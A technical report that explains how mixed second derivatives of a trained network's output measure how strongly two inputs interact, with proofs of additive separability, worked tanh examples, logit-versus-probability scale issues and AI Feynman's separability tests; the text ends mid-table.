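# Measuring how strongly a trained network couples two inputs with second-order derivatives

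## What the score measures, and why separable functions score zero

A trained neural network is a function that computes an output from a list of input numbers, using weights that stay fixed after training. The mixed second derivative of this function with respect to two inputs measures how much the effect of one input on the output depends on the value of the other. It is a common way to find out which inputs a network combines and which contribute separately.

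Let f(x₁, x₂) be the yield a network predicts for a field from rainfall x₁ and fertiliser x₂. Real networks usually have more inputs, and many have several outputs, in which case f is one chosen output. For a classifier, f is usually the logit of one class, the raw score before conversion into a probability. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) uses this logit.

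The first derivative ∂f/∂x₁ is the rate at which the predicted yield changes per extra millimetre of rain, with the fertiliser left as it is. That rate may differ between a field with little fertiliser and a field with a lot. Differentiating it with respect to x₂ gives the mixed second derivative

∂²f / ∂x₁∂x₂,

which is the change in the effect of rain per extra kilogram of fertiliser. From here on it goes by the name of *coupling score*. A positive score means that more fertiliser raises the effect of rain, a negative one that it lowers it. As long as the second derivatives are continuous, the order of differentiation makes no difference, so the score of rain with fertiliser equals the score of fertiliser with rain. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, put the case of a zero score plainly: the one variable can affect the same output as the other, but it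 cannot affect the way in which the output depends on the other. The score also carries units. Measure the fertiliser in grams and every score that involves it shrinks by a factor of a thousand, so a comparison between pairs makes sense only after someone has put the inputs on a common scale.

For n inputs, the second derivatives form an n × n table called the *input Hessian*. The off-diagonal entries are the coupling scores, and each score appears twice. The diagonal entries, ∂²f/∂xᵢ², measure how the output curves along a single input, which is not coupling. *Diagonal Rescaling For Neural Networks* (Lafond, Vasilache and Bottou, 2017) gives the example ½w₁² + log(e^w₂ + e^−w₂). This function curves in both directions, with diagonal entries 1 and 1/cosh²(w₂), but its off-diagonal entry is zero everywhere.

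In most work on training, "the Hessian" means the second derivatives of the training loss (the network's error on its data) with respect to the weights, the w in that example, with the data held fixed. Researchers use that table to choose better training steps. In this report, the weights stay fixed and the input varies. The same theorems apply to both tables, but a finding about one is no evidence about the other. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) uses even the phrase "input Hessian" differently, for the second derivatives of the loss with respect to small disturbances added to the outputs of the network's layers.

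### Three small functions

The first example is f = 3x₁ + x₂². Its derivative with respect to x₁ is 3 for every value of x₂, so differentiating again with respect to x₂ gives 0. The function is the sum of two *main effects*, 3x₁ and x₂², which are parts of the output that each depend on one input alone. The curvature of x₂² appears only on the diagonal of the Hessian, as a 2.

For f = x₁x₂, the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the score is 1 at every point. The two inputs have an *interaction*, meaning a part of their joint effect that no sum of separate effects can reproduce.

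The third function, f = x₁²x₂, has the derivative 2x₁x₂ with respect to x₁. Differentiating this with respect to x₂ gives the score, 2x₁, which is 6 at x₁ = 3, −6 at x₁ = −3, and 0 at x₁ = 0. A coupling score therefore applies to a single point, and how to average it over a data set is a separate question.

For a real network, software computes these derivatives by automatic differentiation. A network is a long sequence of additions, multiplications and a few standard functions, and the derivative of each step is known. The software records the steps as it computes the output, then goes through the record backwards, multiplying the derivatives together by the chain rule. One such pass gives the first derivatives with respect to all inputs and takes a small multiple of the computation needed for the output. For x₁²x₂, one of these derivatives is 2x₁x₂, the derivative with respect to x₁. It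 is also computed in elementary steps, so the software can differentiate it again, and its derivative with respect to x₂ is 2x₁. Differentiating the first derivative for input i gives the whole i-th row of the input Hessian, which contains the scores of input i with every other input. The full table for n inputs takes n such passes. The results are exact up to rounding, whereas an estimate from nearby function values depends on the choice of step size.

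### Zero everywhere means separable

A function of two inputs is *additively separable* if it can be written as a sum g(x₁) + h(x₂). The coupling score is zero everywhere for these functions and for no others.

If f is separable, meaning f(x₁, x₂) = g(x₁) + h(x₂), then ∂f/∂x₁ = g′(x₁). This does not depend on x₂, so the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ is zero everywhere.

The converse needs a way back from derivatives to values of f. Choose two values a and b for x₁ and two values c and d for x₂. The four combinations are the corners of a rectangle. Moving x₁ from a to b changes the output by f(b,d) − f(a,d) if x₂ = d, and by f(b,c) − f(a,c) if x₂ = c. The *corner difference* is the gap between these two changes:

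Δ = f(b,d) − f(b,c) − f(a,d) + f(a,c).

The integral of the coupling score over the rectangle equals the corner difference Δ. With x₁ fixed at s, integrating the score over x₂ from c to d gives ∂f/∂x₁ at (s,d) minus ∂f/∂x₁ at (s,c), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Integrating that difference over s from a to b gives [f(b,d) − f(a,d)] − [f(b,c) − f(a,c)], which is Δ.

If the score is zero everywhere, then Δ is zero for every rectangle. Keep a and c as fixed reference values and let b and d be any x₁ and x₂. Setting Δ = 0 and rearranging,

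f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, c) + f(a, x₂) − f(a, c).

The first term depends only on x₁, the second depends only on x₂, and the third is a constant. So f is separable, and the formula gives its parts. *Optimal value functions for weakly coupled systems* (Koltai and Junge, 2011) proves the result this way with a = c = 0, holding any further inputs z fixed. The result is then f = g(x₁, z) + h(x₂, z), where both parts may depend on z in any way but neither depends on both x₁ and x₂.

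The examples illustrate the identity. Over the rectangle from 0 to 2 in x₁ and from 0 to 3 in x₂, the function x₁x₂ has corner difference 6, which is the area times a score of 1. The function x₁²x₂ has corner difference 12, which is the area times an average score of 2. If the rectangle instead runs from −2 to 2 in x₁, the corner difference of x₁²x₂ is 12 − 0 − 12 + 0 = 0, because positive and negative scores cancel. So Δ = 0 on one rectangle does not prove that a function is separable. *A Comparative Evaluation of Additive Separability Tests for Physics-Informed Machine Learning* (2023) accordingly states the corner condition for every pair of sample points.

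The corner difference Δ can be computed from values of f alone, without derivatives. Tsang and colleagues interpret it in two ways. When the rectangle is small, Δ divided by the area approximates the coupling score. When the rectangle is large, Δ measures how far the four output values are from lying on a plane. A plane is the right comparison because each input takes only two values at the corners, so a straight line can fit any main effect. This test also works for functions with kinks, where second derivatives may not exist.

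A trained network will rarely score exactly zero, but the identity still gives a bound when the score is small. If the score's absolute value never exceeds ε on the rectangle, then |Δ| is at most ε times the rectangle's area, and the separable formula above differs from f by no more than that. Koltai and Junge propose the largest mixed derivative over the whole domain as the natural error measure for approximating a function of many variables by a sum.

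The score depends on the function a network computes, and the parts that make up the function can be a misleading guide to it. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, study models that add up many if-then rules. Several rules may each involve the same two variables and yet cancel in the sum, so that the variables interact weakly or not at all in the model's output. The same cancellation can happen between the internal elements of a network. Koltai and Junge simulated two reactors joined by a weak link. The link changed the function they computed (the lowest cost of steering the system to its target from each starting temperature) by more than 100 percent. Yet the changed function was still mostly additive, since its best approximation of the form V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) had an error of only 16 percent.

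### Where the domain matters, and where one point is enough

The rectangle argument assumes that the score is zero throughout the rectangle. This holds for a network that accepts any numbers as input and has a score of zero at all of them. If the score is checked only where there are data, the rectangle may extend outside the region checked. A score of zero throughout that region still implies that the function is separable there if the region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points.

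If the score is zero throughout an open convex region, then f is separable there, meaning it is the sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂. Because the region is convex, each line of constant x₁ or constant x₂ meets it in at most one segment. The zero score therefore makes ∂f/∂x₁ constant along each line of constant x₁, so ∂f/∂x₁ depends only on x₁. Let g(x₁) be a function with that derivative. Then f − g has zero derivative with respect to x₁, so it is constant along each line of constant x₂ and depends only on x₂.

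The last step fails on a U-shaped region. Suppose the base of the U reaches up to x₂ = 1, and f is zero on the base and the left arm but grows as (x₂ − 1)³ up the right arm. The score is zero everywhere on the U because f does not vary with x₁ near any point. But no sum g(x₁) + h(x₂) fits f, because h would have to be constant to fit the left arm and grow to fit the right arm. Brady and colleagues require unbroken slices for a related step in the theory of learned representations, and also cite a U-shaped region as a failure case. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) note in *Mechanistic Independence* that convex open sets always meet conditions of this kind.

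A non-zero score at a single point proves that the two inputs interact, since a separable function scores zero everywhere, but a zero score at a single point proves almost nothing. For example, x₁²x₂ scores zero at x₁ = 0 even though its inputs interact. Zeros at many widely spread points are evidence that the function is separable, but no finite number of them proves it. Flat regions are especially likely to mislead. *H-Sets* (2026), a method for image classifiers that treats two inputs as interacting when their entry in the input Hessian exceeds a chosen threshold, warns that second derivatives shrink where the network's output has levelled off, so the Hessian may understate the interaction there.

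### Groups of inputs

The natural units are often groups of inputs. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) considers decoders, which are networks that turn a short list of numbers describing a scene into an image. A scene with two balls needs four numbers, a horizontal position and a height for each ball. A decoder is additive if the image is a sum of parts, one for each ball. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) describes such a decoder as rendering each object to its own image and then adding the images.

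For an additive decoder, the input Hessian of every pixel has the following pattern, where "any" marks an entry that can take any value.

| | Position, ball 1 | Height, ball 1 | Position, ball 2 | Height, ball 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Position, ball 1** | any | any | 0 | 0 |
| **Height, ball 1** | any | any | 0 | 0 |
| **Position, ball 2** | 0 | 0 | any | any |
| **Height, ball 2** | 0 | 0 | any | any |

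Such a table is *block-diagonal*. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that a decoder with continuous second derivatives is additive over the groups if and only if the Hessian of each of its outputs has this form everywhere. The proof follows the one for two inputs. If all scores between group B and the rest are zero, the first derivatives with respect to the inputs in B stay the same when the other groups move, so one may compute them with the other groups set to zero. Integrating from the origin to the point z then gives one separate contribution per group:

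f(z) = f(0) + the sum over all groups B of ( f(z_B, 0) − f(0) ),

where (z_B, 0) keeps the inputs of group B and sets the others to zero. Lafond and colleagues prove the same statement for functions of the weights, by switching on one group after another.

Suppose the training images show both balls low, the first ball high with the second low, and the reverse, but never both balls high. For an additive decoder, the corner difference Δ must be zero, so three corners determine the fourth. If the decoder is right about the three kinds of image it was trained on, it is also right about the fourth. Lachapelle and colleagues found that a non-additive decoder failed at this on simulated images.

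Real scenes are not always additive. According to Matthes and colleagues, additivity generally rules out shadows, reflections and partial occlusion, and it allows semi-transparent objects only if nothing refracts and the colours mix by exact addition. When one ball passes in front of another, the effect of the hidden ball's position on a pixel depends on where the front ball is, and the coupling score between the groups measures that dependence.

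Testing pairs of inputs is enough to find the groups. *Deep Divide-and-Reduce in Symbolic Regression* (2026), which is about searching for formulas that fit data, proves that if two groups of variables each separate from a third, then the third separates from both together. This follows almost immediately from the Hessian, because the two assumptions set every entry between the third group and the first two to zero, which leaves the matrix block-diagonal. So if we link every two inputs whose score is non-zero somewhere, the connected clusters give the finest possible split.

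Whether a function is separable depends on the coordinates. The product x₁x₂ equals ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4, so a network that computed it from the sum and the difference would show no coupling between those two inputs. This is why Brady and colleagues had to add an assumption to their theory. Separability also depends on the scale of the output. For positive inputs, the logarithm of x₁x₂ is log x₁ + log x₂, which is separable. In a classifier, the conversion from logits to probabilities is nonlinear, so two inputs with separate effects on the logit will generally have a non-zero score if f is the probability.

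### Three-way interactions

For f = x₁x₂x₃, the coupling score of x₁ and x₂ is x₃. The score is 5 when x₃ = 5 and zero when x₃ = 0, whatever the values of x₁ and x₂. Varying x₁ and x₂ while x₃ stays at zero would therefore reveal no interaction. At the origin, all first derivatives and the entire input Hessian are zero.

Methods of explanation often compare an input with a baseline, a reference input such as all zeros. An interaction between two inputs can disappear when the others are at the baseline, so a thorough test of one pair would try every combination of actual and baseline values for the remaining inputs. With p inputs there are 2^(p−2) combinations. As a compromise, Tsang and colleagues use only two. They compute the squared corner difference, scaled by the area of the rectangle, once with the other inputs at their actual values and once with them at the baseline, and take the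 average. For x₁x₂x₃ with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, the two results are 1 and 0, and the average of ½ still shows the interaction.

Friedman and Popescu define an interaction between three variables through the third derivative ∂³f/∂x₁∂x₂∂x₃, the rate at which the coupling score of x₁ and x₂ changes with x₃. If it is zero everywhere, f is a sum of three functions, each of which lacks one of the three variables. The third derivative is 1 for x₁x₂x₃ and 0 for x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃, although every pair of variables interacts in the second function. Both functions have a score of 1 for all three pairs at the point (1, 1, 1), so distinguishing them by their pair scores requires evaluating other points. The first function's scores vary from point to point, while the second's are always 1.

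A three-way interaction cannot exist without pairwise ones, because if the score of x₁ and x₂ is zero everywhere, so is its derivative with respect to x₃. Pair scores over the whole domain therefore detect every interaction, whatever its order, but they don't show what that order is.

Testing groups larger than pairs directly takes a lot of computation. A network with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. *H-Sets* detects interactions by pairs, citing computation that grows exponentially with the size of the group. Tsang and colleagues build larger groups by merging overlapping pairs. If x₁ interacts with x₂ and x₂ with x₃, all three go into one group. This captures every three-way interaction whose pairs the test has found, but it also groups the inputs of x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, which has no three-way interaction.

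## A small network worked by hand: how nonlinearity produces the score

The smallest network that can couple two inputs has a single *hidden unit*, an internal element that takes a weighted sum z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and passes it through a fixed curve σ, the *activation function*. (Most hidden units also add a constant to z, which only shifts the curve sideways.) If the hidden unit's output is also the network's output, then f = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). Its derivative with respect to x₁ is w₁σ′(z), and differentiating again with respect to x₂ gives the coupling score

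w₁w₂σ″(z).

The weights are constants, so only σ″, the second derivative of the activation function, varies from point to point. A common activation function is tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero. Its second derivative is −2 tanh(z)(1 − tanh²(z)). With both weights equal to 1, the values are as follows.

| Point (x₁, x₂) | z | Output | Slope σ′(z) | Coupling score |
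|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.25, −0.25) | −0.5 | −0.46 | 0.79 | +0.73 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.79 | −0.73 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 | −0.64 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.96 | 0.07 | −0.14 |
| (3, −3) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Because w₁ = 1, the slope column also gives the effect of x₁. At z = 0.5, increasing x₂ slightly moves the hidden unit onto a flatter part of the curve, so the effect of x₁ falls and the score is negative. At z = −0.5, the same increase moves the unit towards the steep middle, so the effect of x₁ rises. The score's magnitude peaks at 0.77 when z = ±0.66 and falls as the curve levels off. Trained classifiers can level off in the same way, as the exclusive-or network will show.

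All six rows come from one function with the same two weights. The coupling is five times as strong at (0.25, 0.25) as at (1, 1) only because the points lie on different parts of the curve. The average score also depends on the region. It is −0.56 over the square from 0 to 1 in both inputs, but exactly zero over the square from −1 to 1, because positive and negative scores cancel.

If σ is a straight line, σ″ = 0 and the score is zero everywhere. Adding more linear layers doesn't change this, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. The popular activation function ReLU, max(0, z), consists of two straight pieces and is covered separately later.

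### The formula for deeper networks

In a deeper network, z is a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier hidden units. Let a = σ(z) be the output of one hidden unit. By the chain rule, ∂a/∂x₁ = σ′(z) · ∂z/∂x₁. Both factors may vary with x₂, so the product rule gives two terms:

∂²a/∂x₁∂x₂ = σ″(z) · (∂z/∂x₁) · (∂z/∂x₂) + σ′(z) · ∂²z/∂x₁∂x₂.

The σ″ term is the coupling that arises in this hidden unit, and the σ′ term is the coupling passed on from earlier layers. Since z is a weighted sum of earlier outputs, its mixed derivative is the same weighted sum of their mixed derivatives. The equation applies to each of those outputs in turn, back to the inputs, whose mixed derivatives are zero.

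On its way to the output, coupling picks up the same weights and slopes as any small change in a would. Their total effect is ∂f/∂a, the *downstream gradient*, which is the change in the network's output per unit change in a. Adding up what arises in every hidden unit gives

∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ = sum over all hidden units of (∂f/∂a) · σ″(z) · (∂z/∂x₁) · (∂z/∂x₂).

This holds for any network whose only nonlinearity is a twice differentiable activation function applied to one number at a time. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, prove the same result for the whole input Hessian, written as one matrix product per layer. They note that it covers convolutional networks, which slide a small set of weights across an image, because a convolution is also a weighted sum. *A Comparative Evaluation of Additive Separability Tests for Physics-Informed Machine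 Learning* writes out the derivative for a network with two hidden layers of three units each, but the printed version has equals signs where there should be plus signs between the contributions.

A network with three tanh units is enough to see the formula at work. Units A and B receive the inputs, with z = x₁ + x₂ for A and z = x₁ − x₂ for B. Unit C receives the sum of their outputs and produces the output of the network:

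f = tanh( tanh(x₁ + x₂) + tanh(x₁ − x₂) ).

At the point (0.75, 0.25), the contributions are these.

| Hidden unit | z | Downstream gradient | σ″(z) | ∂z/∂x₁ | ∂z/∂x₂ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.293 | −0.640 | 1 | 1 | −0.188 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.293 | −0.727 | 1 | −1 | +0.213 |
| C | 1.22 | 1 | −0.493 | 1.206 | −0.366 | +0.218 |

The score is their sum, 0.24. As a check, the corner difference over the small square from 0.7 to 0.8 in x₁ and 0.2 to 0.3 in x₂ is 0.0024, which is 0.24 times the square's area.

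The formula also limits how large a score can get. In a network with one hidden layer, the only factor that varies with the input is σ″(z), whose size never exceeds 0.77 for tanh or 0.25 for the softplus function log(1 + e^z). So no score can exceed that maximum times the sum, over the hidden units, of the absolute product of each unit's two incoming weights and its outgoing weight. Singla and Feizi use the same observation to bound the curvature in every direction at once, which lets them guarantee that no change to an image below a certain size can alter its classification. When they penalized the bound while training digit classifiers, it fell considerably with little or no loss of performance. The size of a score may therefore depend on how the network was trained as well as on the task.

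Some networks also multiply internal quantities. Attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different words, multiplies values by weights when both depend on the input. A product rs of two such quantities adds

(∂r/∂x₁)(∂s/∂x₂) + (∂r/∂x₂)(∂s/∂x₁),

times the downstream gradient, to the score. If r = x₁ and s = x₂, this is 1 with no activation function at all. Attention also rescales its weights so that they add up to one. That step is a nonlinear function of several numbers at once, and it contributes further terms.

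### Hidden units that cancel

A hidden unit contributes to the score of x₁ and x₂ only if its z depends on both. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) prove a version of this that needs no derivatives. For any interaction in a network's output, some hidden unit must receive signals from all the inputs involved. They write that the converse holds "in most cases". The exceptions arise because contributions from different units can have opposite signs and cancel.

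Take two hidden units with the activation function σ(z) = z² and add their outputs:

(x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² = 2x₁² + 2x₂².

At every point, the first unit contributes +2 to the score and the second contributes −2. Each unit couples the inputs, but their sum is separable. In a trained network, the contributions would rarely cancel exactly. If the outgoing weights were 1.02 and 0.98 instead of 1 and 1, the score would be 2.04 − 1.96 = 0.08. A network can therefore have a small score even when its hidden units mix the inputs a lot.

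Methods that use only the sizes of the weights miss the cancellation. The 2017 method of Tsang and colleagues rates a pair of inputs at each unit of the first hidden layer and adds up the ratings. Each rating is an average of the absolute values of the two incoming weights, multiplied by the absolute weights on the way to the output. The average is chosen so that it is zero if either weight is zero. In the example with the squares, each unit would get a rating of 1 and the pair a total of 2, although the function has no interaction. The method has the advantage of needing no data points and working for ReLU networks. Tsang and colleagues also knew that a network can build spurious interactions out of main effects. To discourage this, they trained some networks with a small extra network for each input, whose outputs go straight into the final sum.

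Multiplication inside a network does not guarantee an interaction between its inputs either. If one part computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₁ − x₂, and the network multiplies them, the result is x₁² − x₂², which is separable. *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026) studies networks with elements that multiply. These elements multiply internal features, so to measure interactions between the original inputs, the paper averages absolute corner differences of the complete function from inputs to output.

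Two networks that compute the same function have the same scores, even if their internals differ. Explaining how a network arrives at its output therefore requires a measure at the level of individual units. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) defines one for features that a crosscoder, a separately trained model, extracts from a network's internal activity. For each ReLU unit and each piece of text, the measure compares the unit's output when all features are present with its output when only the feature that contributes most is present. This detects coupling at a unit even if another unit later cancels it.

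### Logits or probabilities

In a classifier with two classes, the last step turns the logit u into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−u). This step acts like one more hidden unit after the output. Its slope is p(1 − p) and its second derivative is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), so the score of the probability is

p(1 − p) · ∂²u/∂x₁∂x₂ + p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) · (∂u/∂x₁)(∂u/∂x₂).

If the logit is u = x₁ + x₂, its score is zero everywhere, but the score of the probability p is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). This is about +0.09 at u = −1, zero at u = 0, and about −0.09 at u = +1.

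Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, explains this with the purchase of a house. Let x₁ be how much the buyer likes the house and x₂ how good an investment it is, again with u = x₁ + x₂. Increasing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the probability of a purchase by 15 percentage points if x₂ = −2 and by 23 if x₂ = −1. The effect is 8 points larger in the second case only because the curve from logit to probability is steeper in the middle. Simonsohn calls interactions produced by this curve mechanical, and those already present in the logit conceptual.

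Statisticians have argued about this for decades, because logit regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, has the same last step. Researchers who suspect an interaction put β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂ into the logit and look at β₁₂, which is the logit's coupling score. Ai and Norton (2003) pointed out in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models* that the interaction in the probability differs in size from β₁₂ and may have the opposite sign. In Simonsohn's example with β₁ = β₂ = 1 and β₁₂ = 0.25, the logit's score is positive everywhere, but raising x₂ from 1 to 2 reduces the effect of x₁ on the probability by 8 percentage points. Norton, Wang and Ai report in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models* that a review of 13 economics journals found 72 articles from 1980 to 2000 with interaction terms in nonlinear models, and that none interpreted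 the coefficient correctly.

"Correctly" here means in terms of the probability, and psychologists had already given a reason to doubt that choice. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that the probability of a response matters only as a sign of something underneath, such as the state of a memory, so conclusions about interactions depend on how the two are related. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an invented example in which people forget a list of words over two days. The share they recall falls by the same amount whether they studied the list once or five times, so there is no interaction in recall. But if recall depends on the stored information through an S-shaped curve, the two groups have lost different amounts of information, and there is an interaction in stored information even though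 the score for recall is zero.

In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan work through a case where the sign changes. They simulated a company testing whether a mentoring programme keeps employees from quitting during a pandemic.

| | Probability of quitting, no mentoring | Probability of quitting, mentoring | Change in probability | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Remote workers** | 4.5% | 1.1% | −3.4 points | −1.46 |
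| **On-site workers** | 46.0% | 32.1% | −13.9 points | −0.59 |

The corner difference is +0.87 for the logit and −10.5 percentage points for the probability. Mentoring therefore looks more effective for remote workers on the logit scale and for on-site workers on the probability scale. Rohrer and Arslan think the choice of scale should depend on the decision being made. To prevent as many resignations as possible now, the company should mentor its on-site workers. If they are so likely to quit because of the pandemic, the logit may be the better guide for decisions after it ends.

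Simonsohn makes a similar distinction. A school that wants to know whether texting parents will get more students an A should use the probability, since students who would have got an A anyway cannot improve. If grades are only a stand-in for how involved the students are, he prefers the logit coefficient.

An average effect can hide differences between individual effects. Greene (2010), in *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models*, replied to Ai and Norton that tests of such effects are not necessarily informative. Simonsohn illustrates Greene's objection to averages with effects of +0.11 and −0.08, whose mean of +0.015 describes neither. Gelman (2013), asked whether the mixed derivative of the probability is the only valid test, answered that no single summary fully describes a nonlinear function.

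Norton himself now recommends reporting more than one scale. In *Stata tip 134*, Dow, Norton and Donahoe (2019) give an example in which the probability is 0.05 with neither factor present, 0.10 with either one alone, and 0.19 with both. The corner difference is +0.04 for the probability, exactly zero for the logit, and −0.05 for the log probability.

The logit is the better choice for finding out which inputs a neural network combines, because its score leaves out the coupling that the final conversion to a probability would add to any network. *The Partial Response Network* (2019) calls the logit the natural quantity to infer when there are two classes, and splits a trained network's logit into parts that depend on one input or on several. The probability is still needed to find out how two changes together will alter a predicted risk.

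With several classes, even a logit's coupling score can be misleading. Adding x₁x₂ to every class's logit raises every coupling score by 1 but changes no probability, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Singla and Feizi avoid this problem by using the difference between two classes' logits.

Some interactions remain under every increasing transformation of the output, because such a transformation never changes which of two outputs is larger. If raising x₁ increases the output at one value of x₂ and decreases it at another, it still does so after the transformation, which is impossible for a separable function. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such interactions nonremovable. The coupling in a single tanh unit is always removable, since inverting the tanh leaves w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Two units can produce a nonremovable interaction. In tanh(x₁ + x₂) − tanh(x₁ − x₂),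 for example, the slope in x₁ at x₁ = 1 is −0.93 if x₂ = 1 and +0.93 if x₂ = −1.

When each variable takes only two values, as in many psychology experiments, every interaction without such a reversal can be removed by a change of scale. This is not true in general for functions on a whole region. If a change of scale makes f additive, then f = F(g(x₁) + h(x₂)) for some function F. The ratio of f's two first derivatives is then g′(x₁)/h′(x₂), and the logarithm of that ratio is a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂, so its coupling score is zero. Consider x₁ + x₂ + x₁²x₂ for positive inputs. Increasing either input always raises the output, but the ratio is (1 + 2x₁x₂)/(1 + x₁²), and its logarithm has a coupling score of 2/(1 + 2x₁x₂)². This score is never zero, so no change of scale removes the interaction.

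### The scale and direction of the inputs

Changing the scale of a single input is much less drastic. New units multiply the score by a constant, as with the fertiliser in grams. A nonlinear change t = φ(x₁), such as taking the logarithm of rainfall, divides the score at each point by φ′(x₁). As long as φ′ is never zero, the score is zero at the same points as before.

The sizes of the scores do change with the inputs' units, which matters for any total over several pairs. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) rates each input by averaging the absolute value of its score with every other input and adding the averages, so changing the units of one input can alter the ratings of all the others. Analysts usually avoid this by dividing each input by its standard deviation, and the formula-finding program AI Feynman 2.0 uses a normalised score. The corner difference between two fixed situations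 avoids the problem because it depends only on the scale of the output. *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* standardises the output too, which makes its corner differences comparable between models trained on the same data.

Mixing the inputs is another matter. Rotate the axes by an angle θ, so that the new inputs are s = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ and t = −x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ. The chain rule then gives

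∂²f/∂s∂t = (∂²f/∂x₂² − ∂²f/∂x₁²) sin θ cos θ + (∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂) cos 2θ.

If the input axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the size of the coupling score becomes half the difference between the original diagonal entries of the input Hessian. For example, the energy of a mass on a spring might be 2x₁² + ½x₂², where x₁ is the position and x₂ the momentum. The Hessian's diagonal entries are 4 and 1, and the score is zero. After the rotation, the score is −1.5.

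Rotation can also remove coupling. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the tanh unit at the start of this section into tanh(√2 · s), which does not depend on t. A hidden unit responds to its input only along one direction, and it couples x₁ and x₂ because that direction lies at an angle to both axes. At any single point, some rotation brings the score to zero, as one does for any symmetric 2 × 2 table. But the angle generally varies from point to point, so most functions are not separable on any fixed set of rotated axes.

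A coupling score is therefore useful only if there is a reason to keep the inputs apart, as there is with position and momentum. *A Comparative Evaluation of Additive Separability Tests for Physics-Informed Machine Learning* cites work by Gruver and colleagues on networks that learn the energy of a mechanical system. They attribute almost all of these networks' improvement to the energy splitting into a function of position and a function of momentum.

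## Physical formulas: testing a trained network for separable variables

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a table of data. The computer has to find both the form of the formula and its numbers, whereas in ordinary regression someone chooses the form beforehand. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2020) gives Kepler's work as an early example. Using the best tables of planetary positions of his time, he needed four years and about 40 failed attempts with other oval shapes to find that the orbit of Mars is an ellipse.

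A computer can try all formulas in order of length, but their number grows exponentially with length. If there are 15 possible symbols, including variables, constants and operations, there are about 4 × 10¹⁷ strings of 15 symbols. The longest formula in a common benchmark of physics equations has 40 symbols. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, calculate that even if this formula's structure were known, there would be about 1.4 × 10³² ways to fill in the symbols.

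Now suppose the 15-symbol formula is a sum of two parts, with seven symbols for a function of x and seven for a function of y. If we know this before the search begins, we can search for each part separately, which leaves about 340 million strings to try. We can use coupling scores to find this out, because a function whose score is zero everywhere is the sum of a function of x and a function of y.

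*Deep Divide-and-Reduce in Symbolic Regression* reports a trial in which splitting problems into parts improved the formulas but took longer. The trial used PySR, a search program that evolves formulas by mutation and selection. On formulas that AI Feynman's rules could split, the average R² (the share of the variation in the data that a formula accounts for) was 0.83 when PySR received the whole problem and 0.98 when it received the parts. Over the full test set, the average time per formula rose from 144 to 352 seconds because PySR had to run once for every part.

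### AI Feynman's corner test

AI Feynman, the program by Udrescu and Tegmark, uses the corner difference to look for splits. This requires the function's values at all four corners of a rectangle, and a table of data rarely contains four such points. The program therefore first trains a surrogate, a network that approximates the unknown function at any point. Udrescu and Tegmark used 100,000 data points per formula. The surrogates' typical errors on held-out data were between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of the typical output.

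Let a and c be the average values of x and y in the data. For every data point (x, y), the program computes

f(x, y) − f(x, c) − f(a, y) + f(a, c).

It divides the root mean square of these corner differences by the root mean square of the output, and accepts the function as additively separable if the ratio is less than ten times the surrogate's error. Some margin is necessary because each corner difference combines four network outputs, whose errors can add up even when the true function is separable.

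Once a split passes, f(x, c) is a function of x alone. The program runs from the start on this function, then on the remainder. With more than two variables, it tests every way of dividing them into two groups. Nine variables allow 255 such divisions but form only 36 pairs, so a method that uses pairwise scores needs far fewer tests.

Newton's law of gravitation was one of the nine-variable problems, with the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates as inputs. Matching the units of both sides reduced these to six ratios. Tests on the surrogate then showed that the output depended on four of the ratios only through two differences, which left four variables. A test for products separated the ratio of the masses from the other three variables, and polynomial fitting solved both pieces, though the program had to take the reciprocal of one first. AI Feynman found all 100 equations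 that Udrescu and Tegmark took from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, while the best earlier software found 71.

### A score that does not depend on units

A raw coupling score changes with the units of the inputs, so no fixed threshold can suit every problem. Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, use a normalised version. Let f_xy stand for the coupling score, f_xx and f_yy for the diagonal entries of the input Hessian, and f_x and f_y for the first derivatives. The normalised score is

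S = f_xy² / (|f_xx f_yy| + f_xy²).

| Function | f_xx | f_yy | f_xy | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
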